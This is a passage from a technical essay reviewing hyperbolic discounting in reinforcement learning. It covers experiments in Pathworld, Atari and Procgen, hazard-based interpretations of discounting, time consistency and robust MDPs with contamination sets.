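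There is no obvious way to change the shape of discounting while holding its strength constant. *UGAE* puts a beta distribution over discount factors and describes it by its mean μ and a measure of spread η, where η = 0 gives exponential discounting and η = 1 gives hyperbolic. Pathworld's hyperbolic discount has μ = 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952. Reducing η to 0 at the same mean moves the agent from path 4 or 5 to path 3, a loss of 7%. This also partly changes the strength of discounting, because a hyperbolic discount gives much more weight to the distant future than an exponential with the same mean. In *UGAE*'s calculations over 10,000 steps, a hyperbolic discount needed a μ of about 0.25 to have an effective horizon of around 100 steps, which an exponential has at γ = 0.99.

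The test with uniform hazard rates supports the hyperbolic shape even less. Path 4 is best in that test, at 2.00, followed by path 3 at 1.98 and path 5 at 1.84. The agent with γ = 0.975 chooses path 4. An exact hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 rates paths 4 and 5 equally, so it loses either nothing or 8%, depending on how it breaks the tie.

Even the small advantage in value error seems to be an accident of the approximation. An exact hyperbolic discount would have a mean squared error of 0.268 over the fifteen paths, practically the same as the 0.267 for γ = 0.975. Under uniform hazard, the exact hyperbolic values are too high on every path. The learned approximation gives slightly lower values, which cancels part of the error from the prior and reduces the mean squared error to 0.235.

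### When the available paths change

Fedus and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that γ = 0.975 picks the best path, but reply that an agent using it would act suboptimally if that path were unavailable or if it faced other choices between near and distant rewards. On this view, correct values are useful because they rank all the paths correctly rather than only identifying the best one.

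They are right that this can matter. Suppose the agent can choose only between path 1 and path 10. With γ = 0.975, it values them at 0.98 and 0.80, so it takes path 1. The paths' true values are 0.95 and 1.67, so it loses 43% of the available reward. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 correctly chooses path 10.

No single discount factor would get every pair right. With k = 0.05, the longer of two paths is better exactly when the product of their numbers is below 20. The agent should therefore prefer path 15 to path 1, which requires γ above 0.988, and path 4 to path 6, which requires γ below 0.980. The shape of the discount function matters when the options vary and the designer cannot choose a new discount factor for each set.

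How much this matters depends on which choices the agent faces. Fifteen paths make 105 possible pairs, and an agent with γ = 0.975 chooses wrongly in eight of them. Six of the eight are choices between path 1 and a path of at least 100 steps. If every pair is equally likely, the agent loses about 2% of the available reward on average. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1, twice the true value, chooses wrongly in twelve pairs and also loses about 2%. An agent therefore needs roughly the correct k to get the full benefit of the correct shape, and it cannot learn k from experience if it is trained without hazard.

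All of these are still single decisions. The agent never gets to reconsider after surviving for a while, so Pathworld does not test whether hyperbolic discounting would lead it to abandon its plan. Pathworld also does not involve learning from complicated observations, unlike the Atari games on which the researchers tried the algorithm next.

More recent work shows that better value estimates can accompany worse decisions. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulates an AI system that decides when to encourage a person to pursue a distant goal, such as completing a course of physical therapy, instead of settling for a nearby distraction. The simulated people discount hyperbolically. To predict what each person will do, the system can use either a hyperbolic discount, approximated from 500 discount factors,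 or a single discount factor.

Moore and colleagues set the single discount factor to 1/(1+k), its mean under Sozou's exponential prior. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a system using this factor would never miss a necessary intervention if it also assumed its interventions were as effective as possible. They then ran 5,000 trials in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 8 to 20 states each.

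When the system had to learn how the environment worked, the hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately but earned less reward. Its remaining errors more often led it to predict that someone would reach the goal unaided, so it failed to intervene when it should have. When Moore and colleagues gave it the true transition probabilities, it performed as well as a system with complete information, so its weakness was sensitivity to errors in what it had learned about the environment.

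The two models differed in more than the shape of the discount. The hyperbolic model used the true effect of each intervention, whereas the single-discount model assumed the maximum effect, which makes a system more likely to intervene. Missed interventions were worse than unnecessary ones in these simulations, so this tendency may explain some of the advantage. The discounting also described the people whose behaviour the system was predicting, and the system itself faced no risk of being stopped.

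## Atari and Procgen: whether hazard explains the gains in games

Fedus and colleagues next compared the hyperbolic agent with Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent that combines several earlier improvements, on 19 randomly chosen Atari 2600 games. They trained each agent three times per game. The hyperbolic agent did better on 14 of the 19 games, in some cases by a lot. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

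The researchers added a new hazard when they tested agents in Pathworld, but not when they tested them in the games. Higher game scores could therefore come from better learning of any kind, and a further experiment suggests that they did.

### Learning several horizons without acting on them

The hyperbolic agent, Hyper-Rainbow, differs from Rainbow in two ways. It learns Q-values for many discount factors instead of one, and it chooses actions by combining them into a hyperbolic value. To separate the two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which also learns many sets of Q-values but acts on only one set, which uses an ordinary exponential discount. Multi-Rainbow did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow on the 19 games, and the researchers report no significant difference.

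"Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons" attributes the improvement to learning several horizons as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that an agent learns alongside its main one. Both agents process the screen with one large network, which has a small output layer for each discount factor. Rewards alone give this network little information, and predicting returns over several horizons gives it more to learn from. The network can therefore improve even when an agent acts on a single discount factor, which implies a single known hazard.

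Multi-Rainbow's scores on the full set of 60 games, achieved without hyperbolic discounting, show how large this effect can be. It beat Rainbow on 39 games, lost on 18 and tied on three. Switching from Rainbow to Multi-Rainbow raised the score in Seaquest from about 11,800 to 65,000 but lowered it in Private Eye from 21,600 to 900.

The benefit also depends on details of the learning algorithm. When Fedus and colleagues added the auxiliary task to C51, a simpler agent, it raised scores in nine of ten games. Adding prioritised replay, in which the agent most often replays the experiences it predicted worst, then lowered scores in four of the ten. The agent chose what to replay by averaging its prediction errors over all the horizons, and early results looked better when it used only the error from the longest horizon.

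The comparison is weaker evidence about hyperbolic discounting itself, because Hyper-Rainbow and Multi-Rainbow may have discounted in much the same way. The settings listed for Multi-Rainbow are ten discount factors, a maximum of 0.99 and k = 0.01, and with these the paper's formula places all ten factors between about 0.97 and 0.99. A true hyperbolic discount with k = 0.01 puts 63% of its prior on discount factors above 0.99 and gives a reward 500 steps away a weight of 0.17. A weighted average of exponential discounts with factors up to 0.99 can give that reward a weight of at most 0.007. If Hyper-Rainbow used the same settings, its discount was hardly hyperbolic at long delays, and an agent with a more accurate hyperbolic discount might have behaved differently.

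### Why repeated actions are a narrow kind of hazard

Fedus and colleagues say the result is "not entirely unexpected", because the Atari games contain only a special case of hazard. It comes from sticky actions, which means that at each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one.

A repeated action doesn't end the game by itself. It is harmless in open space but may be fatal next to an enemy, so the danger depends on where the agent is, and the agent can reduce it by keeping its distance. The 25% chance of a repeat is also the same in every episode, and the agent experiences it throughout training, so it can learn from its losses how much room to leave. Sticky actions therefore lack the varying or unknown rate that Sozou's argument for hyperbolic discounting requires. They also can't show whether discounting protects against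 unseen risks, because the agent trained with them.

Multi-Rainbow's discount factor of 0.99 also does not look like a realistic belief about survival. It would mean an average lifetime of 100 steps, but the experiments allowed episodes of up to 27,000.

### Unseen levels in Procgen

Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, comes closer to testing the claim about unseen risks. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on levels it has never seen. *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2022) argues that an agent should discount hyperbolically because each new level has its own unknown hazard rate.

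They added hyperbolic discounting to PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action directly. PPO relies on the advantage of an action, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average. For a single discount factor, one estimate of the advantage is

reward + γ × V(next state) − V(present state)

where V is the value function for that γ. The new agent learns five value functions with five discount factors, calculates an advantage from each, and combines them with weights that approximate a hyperbolic discount. If the combined number is positive, PPO makes the action more likely.

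After 25 million training steps, the new agent scored up to 200% higher than ordinary PPO on unseen levels, and Nafi and colleagues report that it did well on more than half of the tasks. But ordinary PPO learned one value function and the new agent learned five, so the comparison changes both the auxiliary task and the discount. Nafi and colleagues left experiments that might separate their effects to future work.

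In *Efficient Multi-Horizon Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ali, Nafi and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on all 16 games. They trained three versions of Rainbow for 25 million steps, with five runs per game. One learned a single horizon with γ = 0.99. The other two learned the same five horizons, but one acted on γ = 0.99 and the other on a hyperbolic combination. These two share the same auxiliary task and differ only in how they choose actions.

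On unseen levels, the agents that learned several horizons matched or beat the single-horizon agent in every game except Heist and StarPilot. The hyperbolic way of choosing actions was marginally better than the other in most games, though not all, and scored higher when Ali and colleagues pooled the results. They take this to mean that learning several horizons is more than an auxiliary task, and that the discount used for acting also matters.

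Hyperbolic discounting may matter for a reason unrelated to hazard. Ali and colleagues set k = 0.1, which gives a reward 10 steps away a weight of 0.50 and a reward 100 steps away a weight of 0.09. With γ = 0.99, the weights are 0.90 and 0.37. The hyperbolic agent was much more short-sighted, and a single lower discount factor might have done just as well. In Pathworld, k = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 led to the same path, and the game agents had already learned values for five discount factors, including 0.951. Ali and colleagues tried acting on the lowest of the five, 0.906, in four games. The hyperbolic agent did better in three and roughly tied in the fourth, but they did not test the three discount factors between 0.906 and 0.99.

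Another master's-level experiment suggests that this check is worth making. In *Discounting Strategies for Planning in Hazardous Environments*, Salvador (2024) measured the rewards that agents actually collected in a seven-path version of Pathworld with random hazard rates. Even with the correct k, the hyperbolic agents only matched the best exponential agent.

The results on the training levels also count against the hazard explanation. If hyperbolic discounting protected agents specifically from unfamiliar risks, its advantage should be larger on unseen levels than on training levels. Ali and colleagues found that the three agents' relative performance was much the same on both, except in Heist.

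In a shorter version of the study, *Multi-Horizon Learning in Procedurally-Generated Environments for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ali, Duong and colleagues attribute the spread across games to the link between an agent's prior belief about risk and its discount function. They may be right, but they did not measure the hazard in any of the games. Testing the idea would mean checking whether hyperbolic discounting helps most in the games where the hazard rate varies most.

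### Whether episode length measures hazard

Nafi and colleagues offer some evidence that the hazard in Procgen is uncertain. They ran trained agents for 1,000 episodes on unseen levels of eight games and found that episode lengths varied widely.

However, episode lengths vary widely even when the hazard is fixed and known. With a 1% chance of stopping at each step, one episode in twenty ends within 5 steps and another one in twenty lasts about 300 steps or more. Evidence that the hazard differs between episodes would have to come from the shape of the distribution. If the hazard did differ, the proportion of surviving episodes that stop at each step would fall over time, as in Sozou's model.

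Episodes can also end in success. An agent that solves a maze in 40 steps has a short episode but may have faced no danger. An estimate of hazard has to separate these endings from deaths.

Skill is a more serious problem. Suppose a level contains ten pits. An agent that clears each pit 90% of the time finishes the level 35% of the time, while one that clears each pit 99% of the time finishes 90% of the time. Episode length therefore depends on the policy as well as the level, so the hazard is action-dependent. Learning to jump is a better response to pits than lowering the discount factor, which doesn't teach the agent to jump.

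Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, model tasks in which chance alone sets the length of each episode, as when a visitor leaves a website after an unpredictable time. The right discount function is then the survival function, which an agent can estimate from the fraction of past episodes that lasted to each step. They prove that for exponential discounting, an agent that estimates the weights this way loses about as little reward over many episodes as one that knows them from the start, apart from logarithmic factors. They contrast this with tasks in which the policy affects the distribution of episode lengths. The equivalence between the discount function and the survival function fails in such tasks, which include Procgen.

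### Attempts to learn the hazard

Estimating hazard from episode length works well when the hazard does not depend on the agent. Salvador tested this in a grid of 100 cells, about 30% of which contained rewards. The agent knew the map but not the hazard rate. It began with a rough belief about the chance of an episode ending at each step and updated it after every episode. In effect, it divided the number of deaths by the total of deaths and steps survived, including a few imaginary episodes to represent its initial belief. It then chose whichever of ten precomputed policies had the discount factor closest to one minus this estimate.

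With a true hazard of 0.05, the estimate settled near the right value after about 20 episodes. At rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the agent soon earned almost as much as one that had been told the rate. Salvador also made the hazard rise and fall between 0.01 and 0.19 every 50 episodes. The agent could follow these changes only by regularly reducing the influence of old episodes, which cut its mean squared error from 0.0065 to 0.0024.

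This agent adapts to a hazard by dying repeatedly and adjusting its discount factor between lives. Its results show that a matching discount factor is useful, which the equivalence already implies, but the agent has experienced the risk by the time it adjusts. A robot that can't be replaced couldn't use this method.

*Hyperbolic Discounting in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends hazard priors to several agents. It defines a hazardous Markov game, a version of the hazardous Markov decision process in which agents share an environment and a reward. The experiments test hierarchical agents, which break a task into smaller parts, in a grid of four rooms and in the Atari game Pong. Hyperbolic discounting earned higher returns in about half of the comparisons. The paper reports no hazard rate for these tests, so they provide evidence about discounting in hierarchical agents but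 not about survival in a hazardous game.

All the game-playing agents described here also keep the same weights on their discount factors however long they have survived. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticises this practice because it restarts the agent's clock at every step.

### What a decisive game experiment would need

A decisive experiment would train agents in games with no added stopping rule, then test them with a rule that ends the game at each step with some probability, regardless of the agent's state or actions. The experimenters would test several average stopping rates, including zero, and score agents by the undiscounted points they collect before the game ends. The rate would be the same in every episode in one set of tests and drawn anew for each episode in another.

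Every agent would need to use the same network architecture and learn the same horizons, differing only in its rule for choosing actions, so that the auxiliary task could not explain a difference in scores. The rules compared should include a hyperbolic combination and each single discount factor, since otherwise a hyperbolic agent might score higher just by being more short-sighted. A stricter version would train one network and change the rule only at test time, which would also rule out differences in what the agents had explored.

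As in Pathworld, larger rewards must take longer to reach. The games must also be short enough for the chosen hazard, because at 1% per step, few agents would get past the opening of a long Atari game.

If discounting protects agents from the new hazard, the best discount factor should fall as the hazard rises, and lower values should begin to outperform γ = 0.99. A hyperbolic agent with the right k should have its clearest advantage when the hazard rate varies between episodes, and should do no better than an agent with the matching single discount factor when the rate is fixed. If the same agent outperforms the others by the same margin at every rate, including zero, the hazard does not explain its advantage.

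## Repeated choices: what surviving should teach the agent

When an agent makes several choices in one episode, it knows at each later choice that it has survived so far. In Sozou's model, this should lead it to expect a lower hazard and discount less steeply. The hyperbolic agents in the Atari and Procgen experiments instead apply the same curve, 1/(1+kt), at every step, with t counted from the present, as though the episode had just begun.

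The equivalence between discounting and hazard justifies using the discount curve to rank whole policies from the start of an episode, but not restarting the curve to rank them again later. Fedus and colleagues prove the equivalence for one fixed policy at a time, assuming that the environment draws a hazard rate from the prior when the calculation begins. That assumption fits an agent starting an episode, but not one that reaches the same state after surviving 20 steps under a single rate.

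### A plan the agent abandons

Suppose an agent with k = 0.05 can take a reward of 10 at step 20, or pass it up and collect 13 at step 28. At the start, the two are worth

10/(1 + 0.05 × 20) = 5.00 and 13/(1 + 0.05 × 28) = 5.42

so the agent should plan to wait for the 13.

If the agent survives to step 20 and restarts the discount curve, the 10 has its full weight and the 13 is worth 13/(1 + 0.05 × 8) = 9.29, so it takes the 10. If it instead updates its hazard estimate, its expected hazard falls from 0.05 to 0.025 by step 20. Its probability of reaching step 28, given that it has reached step 20, is (1/2.4)/(1/2), or 83%. That makes the 13 worth 10.83, so the agent waits as planned.

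The restarting agent changes its plan at step 14, well before step 20. It had planned to wait, but now plans to take the 10, although the rewards and the environment have not changed. It loses about 8% of the available reward by switching.

A restarting agent can lose much more after surviving longer. Suppose an agent has survived 100 steps and then faces Pathworld's choice of fifteen paths. Its expected hazard should now be 0.0083, which makes path 11 the best, with a value of 5.48. A restarting agent would take path 4 or 5, as it would at the start, and lose 36% or 24% of that value. An agent with γ = 0.975 would also take path 4. Hyperbolic discounting could therefore help more here than it did in Pathworld's single choice, but only if the agent keeps track of how long it has survived.

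Updating also makes a wrong prior matter less. An agent that starts with k = 0.2, four times too high, loses 25% in the original Pathworld. After surviving 100 steps, its expected hazard is 0.0095, close to the correct 0.0083. It would then choose path 10 and lose less than 1%.

### If the hazard changes at every step

If the environment instead draws a new hazard rate at every step, the agent learns nothing from surviving, and the correct discount is exponential, here with γ = 1/(1+k) ≈ 0.952. The table applies all three methods to the choice between 10 and 13.

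| Method | 10, seen from the start | 13, seen from the start | 10, seen from step 20 | 13, seen from step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, restarting | 5.00 | 5.42 | 10 | 9.29 |
| Hyperbolic, updating (correct if one rate lasts all episode) | 5.00 | 5.42 | 10 | 10.83 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.952 (correct if the rate is new at every step) | 3.77 | 3.32 | 10 | 8.80 |

The restarting agent matches neither environment. It makes the right plan and then abandons it if one rate lasts the whole episode. If the rate is new at every step, it makes the wrong plan but happens to correct it in time. Had the later reward been 14.5, at step 20 the agent would have valued it at 10.36 and waited, although it was worth only 9.81.

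Restarting is most nearly right in an environment that keeps one hazard rate between decisions and draws a new one at each decision. Even there, the agent would have to multiply the discount weights for successive stretches. At the start, the reward of 13 would be worth 13 × 0.5 × 0.714 = 4.64, because the agent must survive 20 steps under one rate and 8 under another. A single hyperbolic curve over all 28 steps gives 5.42.

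### Time consistency

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) calls a policy time consistent if it matches the agent's earlier plans. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example of inconsistency. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches, many of them want to put it off. Researchers call this a preference reversal.

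Dasgupta and Maskin point out that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings. It can mean that, across separate decisions, people are more patient when choosing between two distant rewards than between two near ones. It can also mean that people become less patient about the same decision as it gets closer. Sozou's model explains the first pattern but not the second. A hazard that falls on a known schedule doesn't explain the tax example either. The hazard between April 1 and April 15 is the same whether a person considers it in February or in March, so their preference should not change.

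Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed which discount functions cause such conflicts. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, can revise the plan at any date, and discounts by distance from the present. This person will keep to the original plan only if the discount function is exponential. In 1956, the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is the weight at two years divided by the weight at one. In 1957, it is the weight at one year divided by the weight at zero. The plan holds only if these ratios are equal. Applying the same argument to other dates shows that the ratio between consecutive years must be constant, as it is in exponential discounting.

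In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter generalise this result to agents whose discount function changes with age. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time consistent if, in every environment, the best policies under its earlier and later weights choose the same actions from then on. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this happens exactly when the later weights are a multiple of the original ones:

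dₖ(t) = αₖ d₁(t) for every t from k onwards

The multiple αₖ doesn't affect the agent's choice because it scales every option equally. The converse follows from considering a choice between two rewards at different times. If the ratio of their weights ever changed, the agent would reverse its choice for some pair of rewards.

The updating agent passes this test. Once it has survived to step k, it weights a reward at step t by s(t)/s(k), where s is the survival function. This is the original curve divided by a constant, so an agent can discount hyperbolically and still be time consistent if it counts t from the start of the episode. If it counts t from the present, it is time consistent only if it discounts exponentially.

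Lattimore and Hutter also show how badly an inconsistent agent can behave. Suppose an agent can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after for 3/4, and so on, and that it cares only about the present step and the next. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. If we read its discount function as a belief about hazard, the agent is certain that it won't survive past the next step, and it stays certain however many times it survives. Lattimore and Hutter also prove a limit on the loss that shrinks with the differences between successive discount functions, so small inconsistencies such as rounding errors are not a serious problem.

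Strotz suggests that an agent that foresees its own inconsistency either bind itself in advance or choose the best plan that its later self will follow. In the choice between 10 and 13, a restarting agent would give up as much as 0.42 of expected reward at the start to have the 10 removed as an option. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game. They prove that the game always has an equilibrium, a policy from which no single self would gain by departing, but it can have several that earn different amounts. When discounting represents hazard, a simpler remedy is for the later selves to use the evidence they ignore, because all the selves want the most total reward and disagree only because of that omission.

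However, a change of mind isn't always a mistake. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example of a blackbird waiting for fruit, suppose that crows arrive at a known hazard rate of 0.1 and that fruit ripens early at a rate of 0.02. Raspberries worth 10 should ripen at step 10 and blackberries worth 18 at step 20. At the start, the expected value of waiting is 4.21 for the raspberries and 4.57 for the blackberries. If neither has ripened by step 9, these values are 9.06 and 7.31, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. Part of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and much of that chance has gone. A good plan would have included the switch from the start.

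### Policies that depend on time

If the agent's actions don't affect the hazard, elapsed time contains all the evidence about it that an episode provides. The agent can therefore act optimally if it knows the state and the time. Schultheis and colleagues use this to solve the problem in continuous time. Their value function V(x,t) gives the expected future reward in state x at time t, and it satisfies

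h(t) V(x,t) = max [reward rate + ∂V/∂t + expected rate of change in V as the state moves]

where the maximum is over actions and h(t) is the expected hazard after surviving to time t. The left side is the rate at which the agent expects to lose value to the hazard. With a known constant hazard, ∂V/∂t is zero.

Schultheis and colleagues solve the equation by training a neural network to estimate the value from a state and a time. They pick states and times at random, calculate how far apart the two sides of the equation are, and adjust the network to shrink the gap.

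They tested the method on two simulated problems, using a gamma prior over hazard rates. In one, a person repeatedly chooses between spending income for an immediate reward and investing it for future interest. The best policy is to spend at first and invest later. A simplified version with fixed interest shows why. With a gamma prior of shape 2 and rate 200, the expected remaining lifetime is 200 steps at the start and grows by one step for every step survived. If investing 1 unit of income earns 0.004 per step, it is worth 0.8 at the start, 1 after 50 steps and 1.2 after 100. Spending the unit is always worth 1, so the person should start investing after 50 steps.

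In the other problem, an agent on a line can move towards a small reward nearby or a large one further away, and moving carries a penalty. It first goes to the small reward and stays there until it has survived long enough to set off for the large one. With exponential discounting, neither policy changes over time. Schultheis and colleagues call the policy changes in the two problems preference reversals, but these are towards patience, the opposite direction from the restarting agent's, and the optimal plan includes them from the start.

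Their method requires a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions, and they expect it to be slow with large state spaces. They also criticise Fedus and colleagues for using a policy that does not change with time.

*Decoupling Time and Risk*, by Moghimi, Coache and Ku, takes up this criticism and applies time-dependent policies to Atari. With dₜ as the discount at step t, counted from the start of the episode, the Q-values satisfy

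Qₜ(s,a) = R(s,a) + (dₜ₊₁/dₜ) × (highest Qₜ₊₁ in the next state, on average)

For k = 0.05, the ratio dₜ₊₁/dₜ is 0.952 at the start, 0.976 at step 20 and 0.992 at step 100. Under the survival reading, this ratio is the chance of surviving the next step, given that the agent has survived so far.

Moghimi and his co-authors trained an Atari agent that learns values for ten discount factors and changes how it combines them as the episode goes on. At step t, it multiplies the original weight of each discount factor γ by γᵗ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to a prior over discount factors. With an exact hyperbolic prior at k = 0.05, discount factors above 0.99 have 18% of the weight at the start, 33% after 20 steps and 70% after 100. They justify the method as a way to commit the agent to the preferences it had at the start, but the formula is the same. Their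 algorithm also trains all ten sets of values on the same next action, so that the combined value refers to one policy.

They also simulated an investor who, over 30 periods, can buy one goal halfway through and another, worth twice as much, at the end. The hyperbolic investor bought the early goal in 44% of runs, compared with 28% for an exponential investor with γ = 0.99. The paper describes this as preference reversal, but a simpler explanation is that the hyperbolic investor discounts more heavily. The weight it gives to rewards falls by 30% between the two dates, compared with 14% for the exponential investor.

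### The Atari comparison

The researchers trained their agent and several others on 50 Atari games for 10 million steps, with three runs per game. They used k = 0.05 for the hyperbolic agents. The table compares the updating agent, which receives the time step as an input, with each of the others.

| Compared with | Does the other agent receive the time step? | Games in which the updating agent did better | Median improvement |
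|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, restarting, as in Fedus and colleagues | No | 39 of 50 | 18% |
| Hyperbolic, restarting | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8% |
| Ten horizons, acting on the largest γ | No | 36 of 50 | 17% |
| One horizon, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51% |

The mean improvement over the agent modelled on the one used by Fedus and colleagues was 40%. It fell to 16% when the restarting agent also received the time step, so a good part of the original advantage seems to come from knowing the time. The rest is probably not luck, because if the two agents were equally good, a given one would win at least 33 of 50 games only about 2% of the time.

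This still doesn't show that the updating agent does better because it has inferred the hazard correctly. With an exact hyperbolic curve, its expected hazard falls below 1% per step after 80 steps and to about 0.1% after 1,000, while the restarting agent keeps acting as though it had a 5% chance of stopping at the next step. The updating agent is therefore much more far-sighted for most of a long game, which may be an advantage in itself. The agent that acts on the largest discount factor is also far-sighted, but it doesn't receive the time step. Testing an agent with both a single long horizon and the time step would have helped separate the two explanations.

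The games also contained no hazard of the kind the discount represents. The researchers turned off sticky actions and added no random stopping. An agent that raises its estimated chance of survival therefore becomes more accurate, while a restarting agent continues to discount for a hazard that doesn't exist. The results suggest that updating helps an agent recover from an overly pessimistic prior in a safe environment. They provide no evidence about how the agent would perform under a real hazard absent from training.

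### How far the objection reaches

The objection to restarting doesn't apply when the agent makes its only decision at the start of an episode, because it has not yet survived anything. Pathworld is such a problem, so its results still hold.

Updating can be worse than restarting if the hazard rises. Suppose an agent with k = 0.05 has survived 500 steps. Its expected hazard is now 0.0019, but the true rate then jumps to 0.05. If it can take 10 now or 13 in 8 steps, it values the 13 at 12.80 and waits, although at the true rate the 13 is worth only 8.71. A restarting agent would value it at 9.29 and correctly take the 10. A long record of survival may therefore mislead a machine that wears out or a robot that moves somewhere more dangerous. If the hazard changes only occasionally, the agent should still learn from surviving but give less weight to older evidence.

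Experiments could distinguish these cases by adding random stopping to a task with repeated choices. If each episode has one hazard rate, the updating agent should do best, and its advantage over the restarting agent should grow with episode length. If the rate is redrawn at every step, an exponential agent with γ = 1/(1+k) should do best, and the updating agent should wait too long for distant rewards. Neither Schultheis et al. nor Moghimi et al. tested an updating agent under a hazard distribution different from the one it assumed.

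## Car Racing: a lower discount factor against changed dynamics

So far, a hazard has mostly meant something that stops the agent. An environment can also differ from the one a policy trained in without stopping the agent, as when a car's brakes wear or its engine loses power. Reading γ as a survival probability doesn't cover such changes. Another theorem connects lower discount factors with changed dynamics, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, tested the idea on a simulated racing car. Policies trained with lower discount factors coped better with the changes, but the theorem probably doesn't explain why.

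### Planning for the worst environment in a set

A robust Markov decision process allows many possible sets of transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, instead of the single set in an ordinary Markov decision process. The best policy is the one with the highest worst-case return. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, describe this as a contest with nature, an imaginary adversary that chooses the transition probabilities at each step to make the agent do badly. The uncertainty set is usually centred on the training environment, such as a simulator, and should be wide enough to include the environment the agent will face later.

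For arbitrary sets, finding the best policy is NP-hard, as Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, point out. Researchers therefore usually restrict the set. The simplest restriction lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) explains that the adversary then sees the agent's action before it responds. Under this restriction, one can calculate values a step at a time, as in an ordinary decision process:

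V(s) = max over actions of [r(s,a) + γ × (lowest average V of the next state that the set allows)]

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists several kinds of uncertainty set, including intervals around each transition probability and contamination models. Contamination models are the kind connected with discounting.

### Why contamination lowers the discount factor

In a contamination set, the next state comes from the training environment with probability 1−R, and the adversary chooses it with probability R. Wang and Zou took the idea from robust statistics, where Huber used it in 1965 to model data with a small proportion of arbitrary errors.

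The adversary's best move is always to send the agent to the state with the lowest value, V_min. The equation above therefore becomes

V(s) = max over actions of [r(s,a) + γ(1−R) × (average V of the next state)] + γR × V_min

where the average uses the original transition probabilities. The last term is the same for every state and action, so it can't affect which action is best. The rest is the ordinary equation with the future weighted by γ(1−R) instead of γ.

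The constant also feeds back into the values of later states, so it remains to check that this changes nothing. Let U be the best achievable value in the training environment at discount factor γ(1−R), and suppose that V is U plus some number D that is the same in every state. Substituting this into the equation gives

D = γ(1−R)D + γR(U_min + D), so D = γR × U_min / (1−γ)

The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so this is the robust value. Adding D to every state's value doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the best robust policy is the ordinary best policy with discount factor γ(1−R).

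Wang and colleagues prove this result, and *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also proves it, with the same value for D. The adversary in the second paper is slightly weaker because it must use the same distribution of next states everywhere. This makes no difference, since it would choose the same worst state everywhere even without this restriction.

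For example, suppose an operator discounts rewards at γ = 0.95 and wants protection against an adversary that intervenes on 5.3% of steps. The matching discount factor for training is 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 after 1 step and a reward of 2 after 10 steps, the large reward is better at γ = 0.95 (worth 1.20, against 0.95 for the small one), but the small reward is better at γ = 0.90. The robust agent takes the small reward because waiting for the large one gives the adversary ten chances to intervene instead of one.

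Wang and Zou built the adversary into Q-learning. Their agent adjusts each estimate towards

reward + γ(1−R) × (highest Q-value in the next state) + γR × (lowest value of any state)

They report that it earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning after training in an inaccurate model of the environment. They also prove that it converges to the best robust Q-values when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. In that case, ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of γ(1−R) would lead to the same policy, so their results are also indirect evidence for lowering the discount factor.

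### What the fail state adds

Zhang and colleagues also assume that every environment in the set has a fail state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing. If no reward is negative, this is the worst state, so V_min and D are both zero. The robust value then equals the ordinary value at a discount factor of γ(1−R). Without a fail state, the two values can differ, and only the policies that maximize them have to be the same.

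With a fail state, the adversary does the most damage by ending the run, so the worst case in the contamination set is the fixed-hazard environment from the survival reading. If anything might happen on 5% of steps, a policy will still earn at least as much on average as it would if every such event ended the run. This guarantee covers more environments than the one from the survival reading, but it is only a minimum, and some other policy may earn much more in any particular environment in the set.

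Zhang and colleagues need the fail state because their agent must also meet constraints, which are minimum scores for things other than reward, and they judge each score in its own worst case. Without a fail state, the worst state for reward might differ from the worst state for a constraint, and both could depend on the policy, so the extra terms would no longer be a harmless constant. They prove that for uncertainty sets in general, the standard way to improve a policy, choosing the best action in each state separately, can't solve such problems. Because a fail state is the worst outcome for every score, it reduces the problem to an ordinary constrained one with a lower discount factor.

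### A danger the agent can't avoid

The adversary in a contamination set intervenes equally often whatever the agent does, and always sends it to the same worst state. A car beside a cliff therefore faces the same risk as a car in an empty field. Training against this adversary teaches an agent to value future rewards less, but gives it no reason to keep away from the cliff. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the extra term is independent of the policy, so the method can't represent a hazard that depends on the agent's actions. Hu and colleagues call the caution that comes from a lower discount factor "coarse", because one number applies to every state and action.

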